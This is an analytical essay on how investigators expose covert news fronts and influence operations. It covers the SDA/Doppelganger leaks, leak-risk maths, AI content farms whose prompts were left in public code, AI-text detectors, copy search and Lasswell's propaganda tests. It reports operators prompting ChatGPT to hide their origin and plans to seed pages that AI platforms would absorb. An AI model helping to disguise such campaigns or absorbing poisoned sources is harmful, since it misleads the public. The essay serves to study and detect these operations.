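An insider can help expose an operation without knowing who runs it. In 2012 Ryan Smith, who edited copy for Journatic, told the radio programme *This American Life* how the company produced local news for large American newspapers, including the *Chicago Tribune*. Low-paid writers in the Philippines assembled many of the stories, and Journatic published some of them under invented American-sounding names.

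Journatic was a contractor, not a front, because the newspapers knew they were buying from it, though their readers did not. Its founder, Brian Timpone, later helped found Metric Media.

Smith could expose the fake bylines because he saw them in his job. The *Tribune* suspended its use of Journatic within weeks, after also finding plagiarised and fabricated material. A language model can now do most of what he and the writers did. A front that uses one in place of people has no copy editor who might object, and no unwitting freelancers, like those who wrote for the Russian front Peace Data, who could at least describe the people who hired them.

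### Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency

Some of the most detailed documents about a current operation come from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company that works for Russia's Presidential Administration. Since 2022 SDA and its partners have run a campaign that Western researchers call Doppelganger, best known for cloning the websites of real newspapers.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent's request to seize 32 domains, describes a clone of the *Washington Post*. The clone used the paper's design and trademarks and published false articles under the name and photograph of a real *Post* journalist. The other links on the page led to the genuine site. Readers arrived through advertisements or links that fake accounts had posted on social media.

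The clones were black propaganda. ANO Dialog, another Russian organisation in the campaign, created news brands of its own, which were fronts in the usual sense. The same articles appeared on the clones and on these brands.

Researchers and governments had detected the clones from outside well before the documents became public, and the European Union had sanctioned SDA in July 2023. The documents showed how the Kremlin supervised the work. SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. At one, the participants decided to concentrate on Germany because they thought the Germans were "more dependent than the French".

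The participant's minutes refer to the official in charge as SVK. The FBI agent had to infer from the context that this was Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff.

In 2024 an anonymous source also gave SDA files to German news organisations and told them the company had been hacked, according to FinChannel. Outside observations made these files more useful. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined 480 leaked screenshots from Facebook's advertising software with more than 8,000 advertisements researchers had already found. It estimated that SDA's advertisements had drawn over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU after the sanctions of July 2023.

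### The 73 files

More files came out in 2026. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes material that the news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained, including screenshots from a chat system that SDA staff and Kremlin officials both used. Baker and Bengani (2026) reported on the leak for Bloomberg that June in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. They counted 73 files, with contents dating from May 2023 to April 2026.

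The chat users went by aliases such as "Immanuel Kant" and "Bruce Lee". The screenshots show the chats as seen from the account of "Kristin Kiler", an alias that a spreadsheet in the same leak matches to Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. In one chat she is waiting for approval from "SVK", initials that Gambashidze had used in his notes.

One file sets out SDA's projects for 2026, including a "self-populating knowledge base" for Germany, in effect a pro-Russian imitation of Wikipedia. Baker and Bengani report that the plan describes some 200,000 web pages as already created. *Projects 2026*, an English translation of the plan, describes a database of over 200,000 pages but indicates that SDA is still assembling the content, so the pages may not all have been online. The monthly targets include editing 100 articles, promoting them in search results and "training"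 six AI platforms on them. The plan does not name the websites.

A leak can reveal what reading the site would not. At 100 articles a month, SDA would edit 1,200 pages in a year, or 0.6% of the total. A researcher who then opened 100 pages at random would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing no edited page. The other pages might be harmless copies. Baker and Bengani found three Armenian sites that resembled another project in the leak. Pages on those sites came from the Russian-language Wikipedia, and one page no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

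Most of the 73 files carry no SDA logo, and forgery was a real possibility. The KGB had used forged documents, and Time mentions a fake US Army field manual as an example of disinformation. European officials and researchers believed the SDA files were genuine because of their content and because some resembled the documents disclosed in 2024.

Baker and Bengani ran a stronger check using historical internet address records. These confirmed that all 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing software had existed. Almost all had been on one Russian server address, which also appears in the leaked files. A forger would have found it much harder to create matching historical records for 42 websites than to write a convincing plan.

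### Reading a contractor's reports

Genuine documents can contain exaggerations, because a contractor writes reports to keep its client paying. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, used hacked correspondence between SDA and the Presidential Administration. SDA compiled a folder for the Kremlin titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It included American politicians' posts about a yacht that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had supposedly bought, along with other people's attempts to debunk the story.

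SDA was apparently presenting the debunking as evidence of its reach. This fits the findings of *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents. It concluded that outsiders had overestimated Doppelganger's impact and that SDA had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. Journalists who expose such an operation may therefore be giving it evidence that it can report as success.

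The habit of collecting successes also complicates attribution. One internal report in the 2026 leak claims that a false story about Zelensky buying his mother an apartment in Dubai could have reached 86 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* treats the leak as linking the story to SDA but could not verify the figure. Gnida Project, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, is certain that the team behind Storm-1516 wrote the report. Laine and colleagues point out that many of the files have no clear author. But Zakharova exchanged reports on these campaigns in the chats, so the leak is stronger evidence of who the client was than of which contractor did the work.

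It is also unclear how the files got out. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova sent a colleague questions for Gambashidze and for Nikolai Tupikin, who runs SDA's sister company. She wanted to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he had planned to share them. She also wanted to know from Tupikin how a foreign intelligence agency had penetrated the network so easily, and whether he had let anyone in. The Kremlin evidently suspected a break-in but had not ruled out a betrayal.

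Security became stricter, but messages still leaked. They show that by June 2025 one chat user was discussing how to disconnect the webcams and microphones on office laptops, and was also reporting to Zakharova on Gambashidze's movements.

### How likely is a leak?

The physicist David Robert Grimes offered a way to estimate the risk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of giving it away in any one year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If that is the yearly rate of exposure, the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is:

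L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes's lowest estimate of p, the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year, is about 4 in a million. With 5,000 insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.02, so the chance of exposure over ten years is L = 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. With five insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.00002 and L over the same period is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. At values this small, the risk is almost proportional to the number of insiders, so a front that replaces nearly all the staff who know about the operation with software also removes nearly all of this risk.

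The weak part is p, which Grimes based on three secrets that came out: the surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The sample leaves out undiscovered secrets, so the real rate could be lower. But he also counted about 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, and most of them presumably knew nothing about the programme. A smaller N would have given a higher p.

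The FBI case, with about 500 insiders, gives a value of p about 60 times higher than the NSA case. With that value, a front with five insiders would have a 1.2% chance of exposure over ten years, which is still low but shows that the 0.02% is only a rough guide. The model also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, although a badly paid editor and a career intelligence officer have very different reasons to keep quiet.

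The SDA leaks suggest another gap in the model, which counts people who might give a secret away but leaves out hacking. Lyndell describes a team of hundreds. For 500 people over four years, the model with the low value of p gives a 0.8% chance of exposure, yet SDA's documents leaked at least twice in about that time. This is not a fair test, since SDA is so well documented because it leaked. But if the source in 2024 was telling the truth about the hack, nobody at SDA had to decide to talk, and a hacker can copy a company's files whether it has five employees or 500.

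### What an automated front still writes down

Full automation would remove the need for people like Smith, or for a writer like Pathé who has to meet his handlers, but an intelligence service would still need officers like Levchenko who know about the operation. Most of the unnamed witnesses in the 1977 series had also worked for the operator, not the outlets. SDA still has a large human staff. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for it, including writers, translators and video makers.

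Paperwork depends less on whether people or software write the articles. SDA produced plans, targets and reports because the Kremlin was paying and wanted to know what it was getting. The knowledge base for Germany was meant to fill automatically, but it still has an entry in the 2026 plan, with monthly targets like those of SDA's other projects. Somebody also had to approve the money. A contractor that replaced all its writers with software would still need a contract, and its client would presumably still expect reports.

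AI-run publishing also requires written editorial instructions that *Encounter* did not need. The CIA could rely on editors it had helped to choose, but an operator cannot count on a language model to produce articles that fit its politics, so someone has to write prompts specifying which subjects to cover and whom to favour. If those prompts are stored and then leak, they could be better evidence of purpose than anything in *Encounter*'s files. An investigator might still need an invoice or an account name to identify the operator.

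Language models also make it easier to forge a leak, including plausible plans and years of chat messages. Investigators will therefore rely more on checking leaks against records that a forger could not have altered afterwards, as Baker and Bengani did.

The hardest case is a wealthy individual who runs the software alone. They have no client to impress and no superior who expects a monthly report. There may be stored prompts and a hosting bill, but nobody else needs to see them, so the number of people who could leak (Grimes's N) is one.

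## Errors and machine traces in the articles

Even an operator who works alone and tells nobody has to publish articles that anyone can read. Before language models, articles often exposed an operation, because people writing in a foreign language make characteristic mistakes and people in a hurry copy text and pictures.

### Secondary Infektion

In May 2019 Facebook removed 16 accounts, four pages and an Instagram account that it had traced to Russia. DFRLab's report *Operation “Secondary Infektion”* (Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues, 2019) started from those accounts and documented a far larger operation, which had posted on more than 30 platforms and in nine languages, counting its forged documents. The operation spread false stories through throwaway accounts and had no publication of its own, so it was not a front. But its writers, like the staff of many fronts, had to pass as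 locals in other countries.

The writers' English was good but recognisably Russian. Russian has no equivalent of "a" and "the", and they were unsure when to use them. They got the word order of questions wrong ("Why the Democrats collude with Ukraine?") and translated sayings word for word ("there is a shard of truth in every joke"). One account, in the name of Salih Demirkan, used a photograph of the American singer Adam Levine.

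The errors and the choice of subjects supported Facebook's view that the operation came from Russia. The errors were not enough to identify the operator, because Russian speakers live in many countries and work for many employers. DFRLab's *Top Takes* (2019), a summary of the findings, named a Russian intelligence agency as the likely operator but said that open sources were not enough to confirm this.

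The articles read like the work of skilled non-native writers rather than machine translation, so DFRLab inferred that several language teams were working at once. That inference no longer holds, because one person with a language model can publish in nine languages.

Few of the stories spread. The English version of one had no shares, and the German version had 52. The exception was a racist story in German, which a local anti-immigrant outlet worked into a longer article that people shared more than 3,500 times. Those readers saw the story in a real outlet, where clumsy phrasing was much less likely to make them suspicious.

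### Cleaner language

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English social media posts and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, notes that the users could promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose campaigns.

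The institute's website is a useful comparison because OpenAI's models had not written its articles. One article mentions Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition, so someone had probably machine-translated a Russian text. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The photograph of one supposed migration expert showed an Australian professor of food chemistry.

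OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another network that used ChatGPT in the same way. Its members wrote prompts in Chinese and received posts in which they posed as Americans.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed AI-assisted influence campaigns for the analysis company Graphika and found that poor grammar was still common. But Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026 and were probably using AI to write better posts. Operators may differ in how careful they are. Current models rarely make a foreign speaker's mistakes in English, so the errors that remain probably come from older tools or from text that nobody put through a model. Such errors are still worth looking for, but their absence no longer suggests a native writer.

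### Instructions left in public

Automation also produces new mistakes. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake local news sites, sometimes published its own AI prompts in articles and headlines. On a site from another network, Falsos Amigos, an image address in the source code contained what looked like a request to OpenAI's image generator for a "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website".

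A much fuller set of prompts came to light in March 2026. In *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) described AutoBait, their name for a network of more than 200 websites they had found for DoubleVerify, which checks where advertisements appear. Each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but the operators had left their prompts in the sites' JavaScript, code that is sent to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it.

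The main prompt was a template with slots for the title, summary length and number of slides. Its instructions were to put the most shocking points in the first five to ten slides, write blunt headlines such as "A sore that won't heal", and put fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph. Other prompts were for photographs that had to look like accidental phone snapshots, not AI images. If a picture needed a person, the default was a woman over 30 with messy hair and no makeup. The quiz prompts specified an adult American audience.

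The code therefore revealed the purpose, the method, the intended readers and an attempt to pass the pictures off as real. It also named the image model, which cost 4 cents a slide. The longest articles had 56 slides, so an article cost at most about $2.24, compared with roughly $1,900 at Restoration News. Each slide could carry eight advertising banners. AutoBait was a content farm, and nothing in its prompts favoured a politician or a country.

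The prompts did not reveal who the operators were. The domains could also mislead an investigator, since many had once belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

The prompts also contain errors. One has a stray letter after a variable, and another requests 100 quiz questions but specifies exactly three fields for the correct answers. Someone apparently typed at least part of the prompts by hand, so even this network left a sample of human writing.

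If a front made the same mistake, investigators could read its prompts without a leak, but they cannot count on such carelessness.

### How AI-text detectors work

Without such a slip, investigators have to judge from the text itself whether a machine wrote it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the two main kinds of detector to measure AI text on the web. One is a classifier, which learns from large numbers of texts that people have already labelled as human or AI. The other measures perplexity, meaning how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of N words,

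perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

AI text tends to have low perplexity, which means that language models assign its words high probability. Formulaic human writing, such as a weather report, can have low perplexity too. The detector Binoculars accounts for this by using two models. It compares the text's perplexity with a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are according to the other.

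A newer approach is to ask a general-purpose AI model whether a text is AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models with Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier, on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by humans, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One co-author works for Pangram Labs.

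Results on news are also good. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from Pangram, reports that the company puts its own false-positive rate on news at 0.001% and that an independent test by Jabarian and Imas found a rate of 0.08%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and a quarter of the human texts were news articles. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

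Nobody knows for sure which real articles were written by AI, so researchers can only check whether detectors agree. Desai and colleagues' models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labelled human, but on only 78.4% of those Pangram had labelled AI. Russell and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how each program treats articles that mix human and AI text.

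Detectors can be far worse on other kinds of writing. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that false-positive rates on the same academic texts ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. A detector's verdict on an article therefore means little unless the investigator knows how that detector performs in the article's language.

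*Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) says that people struggle to tell AI text from human text, and Manach's experience with thousands of French sites suggests the same.

Models can sometimes also identify the source of a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An investigator could use such a result to decide which company to ask for records. For texts by models from eight other developers, it was right only 35% of the time, and it attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. It also named the human author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. An unnamed writer at a front might be just as recognisable after publishing enough elsewhere, but a fully automated front has no human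 writer to identify.

### Why an AI verdict says little about control

Suppose an AI detector that never makes a mistake scans 100,000 news articles. AI wrote 50,000 of them, including all 100 that came from fronts. The detector flags all 50,000, so it flags 499 other articles for each one from a front. Before the scan there were 999 others for each one, so a flag only about doubles the odds that an article came from a front.

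More generally, if AI writes everything that fronts publish and a share q of everything else, a verdict that an article is AI-written multiplies the odds that it comes from a front by 1/q. The table keeps the assumption of 100 front articles in 100,000 and varies q. The first two values of q come from Russell and colleagues and from Visokay and colleagues, and both include text that AI only partly wrote or edited.

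| Setting for q | q | Other flagged articles per front article | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspapers, summer 2025 | 9.1% | 91 | 11 |
| Web pages, August 2026 | 24% | 240 | 4 |
| The example above | 50% | 499 | 2 |

Better detectors would hardly change this. One that missed 3% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 0.08% of human ones would flag only 40 human articles in the example, but the ratio would still be about 499 to one. Nearly all the other flagged articles really are AI-written, but come from publishers with no hidden operator.

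AI text is especially weak evidence that a site resembling a small local paper is a front, because it is most common in the kind of outlet that astroturf sites imitate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, which include many small businesses and local organisations, contain AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites. In Russell and colleagues' sample, the share was 9.3% for newspapers with a circulation under 100,000 and 1.7% for larger ones.

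Concealing the use of AI is ordinary too. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed it.

AI authorship is therefore weak evidence of hidden control, although it can help alongside other signs. NewsGuard linked about one in eight of the AI content farms it listed to Storm-1516, far more than one in 500, but it listed only sites that also posed as the work of human journalists. A detector scan, like the one run on The Wire by Acutus, is a reason to investigate further.

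### Searching for copies

Copied text can be more informative, because it connects a site to a particular source or to other sites. AFP noticed that the Kalamazoo Times was nearly identical to its sister sites, but a reporter cannot compare an article by eye with every other news site. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) describes an index built for this kind of search. The index covers 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, taken from the news archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages.

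The index uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the archive in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving it. The archive has roughly four trillion characters, so about 42 halvings would narrow the list to one entry. A typical search takes less than a hundredth of a second.

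Lazzaroni and colleagues deliberately kept duplicates in the archive, so a researcher can search for an unusual sentence and see which sites carried it and when. They call identical text appearing on several outlets at once a marker of coordination, but the same search also finds ordinary syndication, such as hundreds of newspapers running one agency story. The archive contains no paywalled articles, and its monthly volume fell after mid-2023, when many publishers began blocking crawlers.

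An exact search fails if someone has changed a word in the phrase. To find near-duplicates, programs can compare short runs of words instead. A 12-word sentence contains eight runs of five words. Changing the sixth word alters five of them, so the two versions share three of 13 distinct runs, or 23%. If an editor changes a few words in a long article, many runs still match. A language model can reword every sentence, leaving almost no matching runs.

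The Falsos Amigos network, which had the logo request in its code, ran 11 domains. According to Fulde-Hardy, in *Falsos Amigos*, they used AI to translate and summarise articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, probably to disguise where the articles came from. Searching for CGTN's sentences would have missed most of this copying, but some of the pictures still had the CGTN logo.

Software can also compare meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured similarity of both meaning and wording on the messaging service Telegram. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel that writes in Russian, scored highest for similarity of meaning but shared almost no wording with English-language channels.

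Two honest reports of the same event also have similar meanings, so a single match proves little. But if article after article on a supposedly independent site matches in meaning one that CGTN has just published, coincidence is unlikely, however thoroughly a model has reworded them.

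## Slant, choice of topics and the client's message

A language model can reword an article until none of the original phrasing is left, but the operator still wants to persuade readers of something, such as that communism is failing or that Sean McCann deserves a seat in the House. The operator's money is wasted if that message is never published. Crewdson found that the CIA's money frequently bought it some editorial control over its outlets, and often complete control. The message reflects the front's purpose, so it should appear in the articles whether people or software write them.

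Some fronts have uses other than persuasion, such as giving intelligence officers an excuse to travel. A front may also publish harmless material for years to build its reputation. But a front that exists to persuade people has to start doing so eventually, and an outsider with enough of its articles can count how often it does.

### Lasswell's eight tests

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 required agents of foreign governments to register, and the US Department of Justice asked Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, to analyse publications that it suspected of carrying foreign propaganda. Rantanen's *Lasswell's Propaganda Concept Goes to Court* lists eight tests for propaganda that Lasswell's group devised and that he hoped would become standard in court.

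| Test | What counts as a sign of propaganda | What the analyst needs besides the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Avowal | The outlet openly takes one side | Nothing |
| Parallel | Its themes match those of a known propaganda channel | That channel's output |
| Consistency | Its articles fit a party's or organisation's declared aims or instructions | A statement of the aims |
| Presentation | It treats one side favourably and the other unfavourably | A standard of balance |
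| Inner | It takes a disproportionate share of its material from one side | Knowledge of who its sources are |
| Concealed source | It uses one side's material without credit | The original material |
| Distinctiveness | Its vocabulary keeps shifting towards one side's language | Samples of that language |
| Distortion | It omits, adds or stresses facts in one side's favour | Other accounts of the same events |

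Several of the tests work only if the analyst already has a suspect. For example, the parallel test can show that a site follows CGTN, but only if someone thinks to compare the two.

### Two trials

The first case concerned Bookniga, a company that distributed Soviet books and periodicals in the United States. Lasswell and three colleagues studied 208 books, 243 advertisements and four periodicals, including *Moscow News*. They marked items as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The periodicals portrayed the Soviet Union almost entirely as a country that had achieved democracy, and nearly always portrayed the United States unfavourably. The group concluded that the periodicals and many of the books were political propaganda.

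This was hardly surprising, since Soviet publishers had produced all of them. The indictment instead accused Bookniga's officers of leaving material facts about the company's contracts with its Soviet principal, Mezhkniga, out of their registration statement. Nobody could have learned about those contracts by reading *Moscow News*. Two of the officers pleaded guilty within an hour of the indictment in December 1939, and a jury convicted three more in 1941.

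Friedrich Auhagen's case was closer to that of a covert front. Auhagen, a former professor at Columbia University, had set up the American Fellowship Forum, whose magazine *Today's Challenge* argued that the United States should stay out of the war and that its interests need not conflict with Germany's. Lasswell's group used *Mein Kampf* to list four aims of Nazi propaganda, such as blaming Germany's enemies for the war. They then counted the articles and editorials that were inconsistent with those aims in Auhagen's publications and in two mainstream magazines.

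| Publication | Share of items inconsistent with the Nazi aims |
|---|---|
| *Today's Challenge* | 12.5% |
| *The Forum Observer*, the newsletter that replaced it | 22.9% |
| *Reader's Digest* | 94.2% |
| *Saturday Evening Post* | 98.6% |

The *Saturday Evening Post* was a good choice for comparison because it was strongly isolationist and the group had presumed that it came closest to Nazi ideology. Its score suggests that isolationism alone did not make a magazine look like *Today's Challenge*. If every item that was not inconsistent with the aims is counted as fitting them, the share that fit was 87.5% in *Today's Challenge* and 1.4% in the *Post*, a ratio of about sixty to one.

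However, the group looked at only a few issues of each, and did not include a magazine whose American editors admired Hitler without being paid to. Such a magazine would probably have scored much like Auhagen's. The count could show that *Today's Challenge* promoted Nazi aims, but not that Germany was behind it. According to the indictment, Auhagen had lectured, organised meetings and written articles for payment since September 1938. Lasswell testified at the trial in July 1941. The jury convicted Auhagen of failing to register as a German agent and distributing propaganda, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

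Lasswell thought it extremely important to separate a description of content from inferences about intention or effect. Defence lawyers and civil servants criticised his results at the time, and Rantanen adds that he overlooked possible bias in the American press. She also questions whether academics should help to prosecute people under new laws that limited free speech. This seems the more serious objection, because the tests use a person's published opinions as evidence against them.

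### An editor's complaint

In 1971 John Allan, editor of the *Canberra Times*, reached a similar verdict about a real front without knowing that it was one. Essentially applying Lasswell's presentation test by eye, he complained to Forum World Features, a news service in London, that "one side of the political argument is being neglected consistently".

Forum grew out of a feature service that the Congress for Cultural Freedom started in London in 1957. In 1965, as suspicion of the Congress grew, the CIA moved the service to a new Delaware company, with the publisher John Hay Whitney as its figurehead. Brian Crozier, the journalist who became its director, had worked with the Information Research Department (IRD), the British Foreign Office's secret propaganda department. When the new service launched in January 1966, it promised editors it would be "independent, without political or national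 affiliations". By 1971 it was supplying 173 newspapers in 65 countries.

Peter Putnis and John Jenks reconstructed Forum World Features' dealings with one customer, the *Canberra Times*, in *Cold War Propaganda, Forum World Features and the Canberra Times, 1965-1973* (2025). Pearls and Irritations' *How CIA propaganda infiltrated the pages of The Canberra Times* recounts their findings. The paper faced a new competitor in Rupert Murdoch's *The Australian* and could not afford its own foreign correspondents. Its owner, Fairfax, bought exclusive Australian rights to Forum's articles for £1,000 a year. The paper printed 284 of them in 1971, at about £3.50 each.

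That was very cheap even then, and Forum lost money. Its choice of topics was also odd. In February 1968 the *Canberra Times* ran a Forum article on racial and religious strife in Mauritius. Putnis and Jenks think it highly unlikely that a truly commercial service would have invested in articles on the island's domestic politics, which had strategic importance but very little commercial value. This one article is weak evidence, because Mauritius became independent the following month and any foreign editor might have wanted an article on it. But if a service keeps paying for coverage few customers would buy, someone else is probably setting its priorities.

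The slant was harder to notice. Some of the articles had nothing to do with the Cold War and covered science, health or how to make a good cup of tea. In the political articles, Crozier wrote about the failure of communist revolutionaries in South America and played down the problems of Franco's Spain. This suited the *Canberra Times*, since Warwick Fairfax had set an anti-communist editorial policy. The paper's international coverage won praise in Canberra and abroad.

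Allan first raised his concerns in November 1970, when he told a Forum representative in London that the service was increasingly pushing a right-wing line. The following year he pointed out to Crozier that a recent selection of articles had been entirely about the state of communism. Fairfax cancelled the contract on 31 January 1973.

According to Putnis and Jenks, Allan did not know that the CIA was subsidising Forum. He could not have learned this from the articles alone, because many journalists held the same opinions without any help from the CIA. He did have good grounds for thinking that Forum was one-sided, which was reason enough to stop buying from it.

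### The 1968 memo

That evidence was an internal CIA memo of May 1968, addressed to the agency's director, Richard Helms. It summarised Forum's first two years and called the service "a significant means to counter Communist propaganda". A handwritten note added that Forum was "run with the knowledge and cooperation of British Intelligence".

Journalists from *World in Action*, a British television programme, found the memo in Washington in April 1975, but accounts differ on how. Steve Weissman, who worked on the published story, writes in a chapter of *Dirty Work*, edited by Agee and Wolf (1978), that the team uncovered it after talking to the usual insiders and that further checks confirmed it was authentic. Teacher says in *Rogue Agents* that the crew spotted it while filming at CIA headquarters, and names Cord Meyer, a senior CIA officer, as its author. Weissman was closer to the events,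 but he may have had a source to protect.

The programme's editor thought the story was too controversial for television, so the London weekly *Time Out* published it instead, in June 1975. A CIA spokesman later confirmed to the *Washington Post* that the agency had owned Forum. The *Canberra Times* did not cover the revelation. *Time Out* received more documents that summer, after it had exposed Forum, from the Institute for the Study of Conflict, a research body that Crozier had founded.

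By then Forum no longer existed. Teacher says the CIA decided to close it in May, just before the article appeared. Lobster's *Appendix 1* argues that the agency had known for some time that the operation was compromised, because it had already vetted a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, and John Marks. The CIA made them delete 168 passages, including one on Forum's work in London.

Readers could have found one other connection by comparing two texts. In *Free Agent*, Crozier (1993) recalls writing a paper on the New Left for IRD, "The New Apostles of Violence", and a condensed version for Forum, "The New Brotherhood of Violence", which appeared in the *Washington Post* and then in *The Times* of London. Comparing them would have given a clear result on Lasswell's concealed-source test, but the original had circulated within the British government, so hardly anyone outside it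 could have done so. Crozier's account also fits badly with a CIA official's claim to the *New York Times* in 1977 that Forum's staff took care to send American clients only legitimate news.

### Harmless articles

Britain also ran feature agencies, which mixed political and harmless articles in the same way. One of them, Lion Features, typically sent out 15 articles a month, and as many as 80 African newspapers used it in 1972, according to Progressive International's *Black Propaganda* (2026). The SEU, the unit that controlled these agencies, added "anodyne" articles on subjects such as health, history and sport to "sweeten the pill".

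An analyst can set harmless articles aside and count only those about a controversy, so harmless articles delay the count but do not prevent it. Suppose a fifth of Lion Features' articles, or three a month, were political. If the service were balanced, each of these would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance that the first ten all favoured the West would be 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand. Ten political articles would take between three and four months to appear, or ten months if only one a month were political.

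Such a result would show that the service took a side, but most newspapers with an editorial policy do too, and the *Canberra Times* might well have failed the same test.

### Searching for a client's name

A message is much better evidence of a client when hardly anyone else has a reason to repeat it. An anti-communist article in 1968 was weaker evidence because many people sincerely held that view, whereas few people write unprompted about a minor Chinese brand of liver pills. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this difference to map a network of accounts that publish paid articles on three Chinese platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai.

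The network sells generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means getting clients into AI assistants' answers. A GEO vendor writes promotional articles and publishes them through accounts on websites that the assistants search. Many of these accounts have names that sound like news outlets or professional experts. The accounts closely resemble astroturf outlets, although most of the clients sell ordinary consumer goods and services and have no political aim.

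There was no list of the network's accounts, so the researchers began by ordering two articles from the network to promote a company they had made up. The accounts that published these articles were the only ones in the study that the researchers knew for certain had carried paid material.

The researchers then used a language model to pick out the names of possible other clients from the titles of everything those accounts had published. They searched for a name only if it referred to one specific entity, the article it came from promoted that entity, other promotional articles used the name in the same form, and ordinary writers rarely mentioned it. Each search turned up more accounts, and the titles of their articles supplied more names.

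Somebody may mention a brand without being paid, so the researchers also needed a rule for deciding which accounts belonged to the network. The account had to have published something in 2025 or later and to show at least one of these signs of coordination:

- It had posted about at least two clients.
- It had used the same title, or nearly the same title, as another account posting about the same client.
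- It had posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did so.

The rule matched 3,755 accounts, including an estimated two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that such searches could reach. Tang and colleagues analysed the articles from 1,985 of these accounts and classified 466,357 articles as paid placements.

### How accurate the map is

To check the rule, an annotator labelled a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the signs of coordination. Of the 72 accounts with a definite label, 65 belonged to the network and seven did not. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 network accounts, a recall of 92.3%. It also accepted five of the other seven, so 60 of the 65 accounts it accepted belonged to the network, a precision of 92.3%.

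These figures are less impressive than they look, because a rule that accepted every account in the sample would have had 90.3% precision and 100% recall. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how well their rule excludes ordinary accounts.

The number of placements is also an estimate, because only 11% of them name an identified client in the title. The researchers inferred the rest from the titles' format, a text classifier or the account's history. An annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles.

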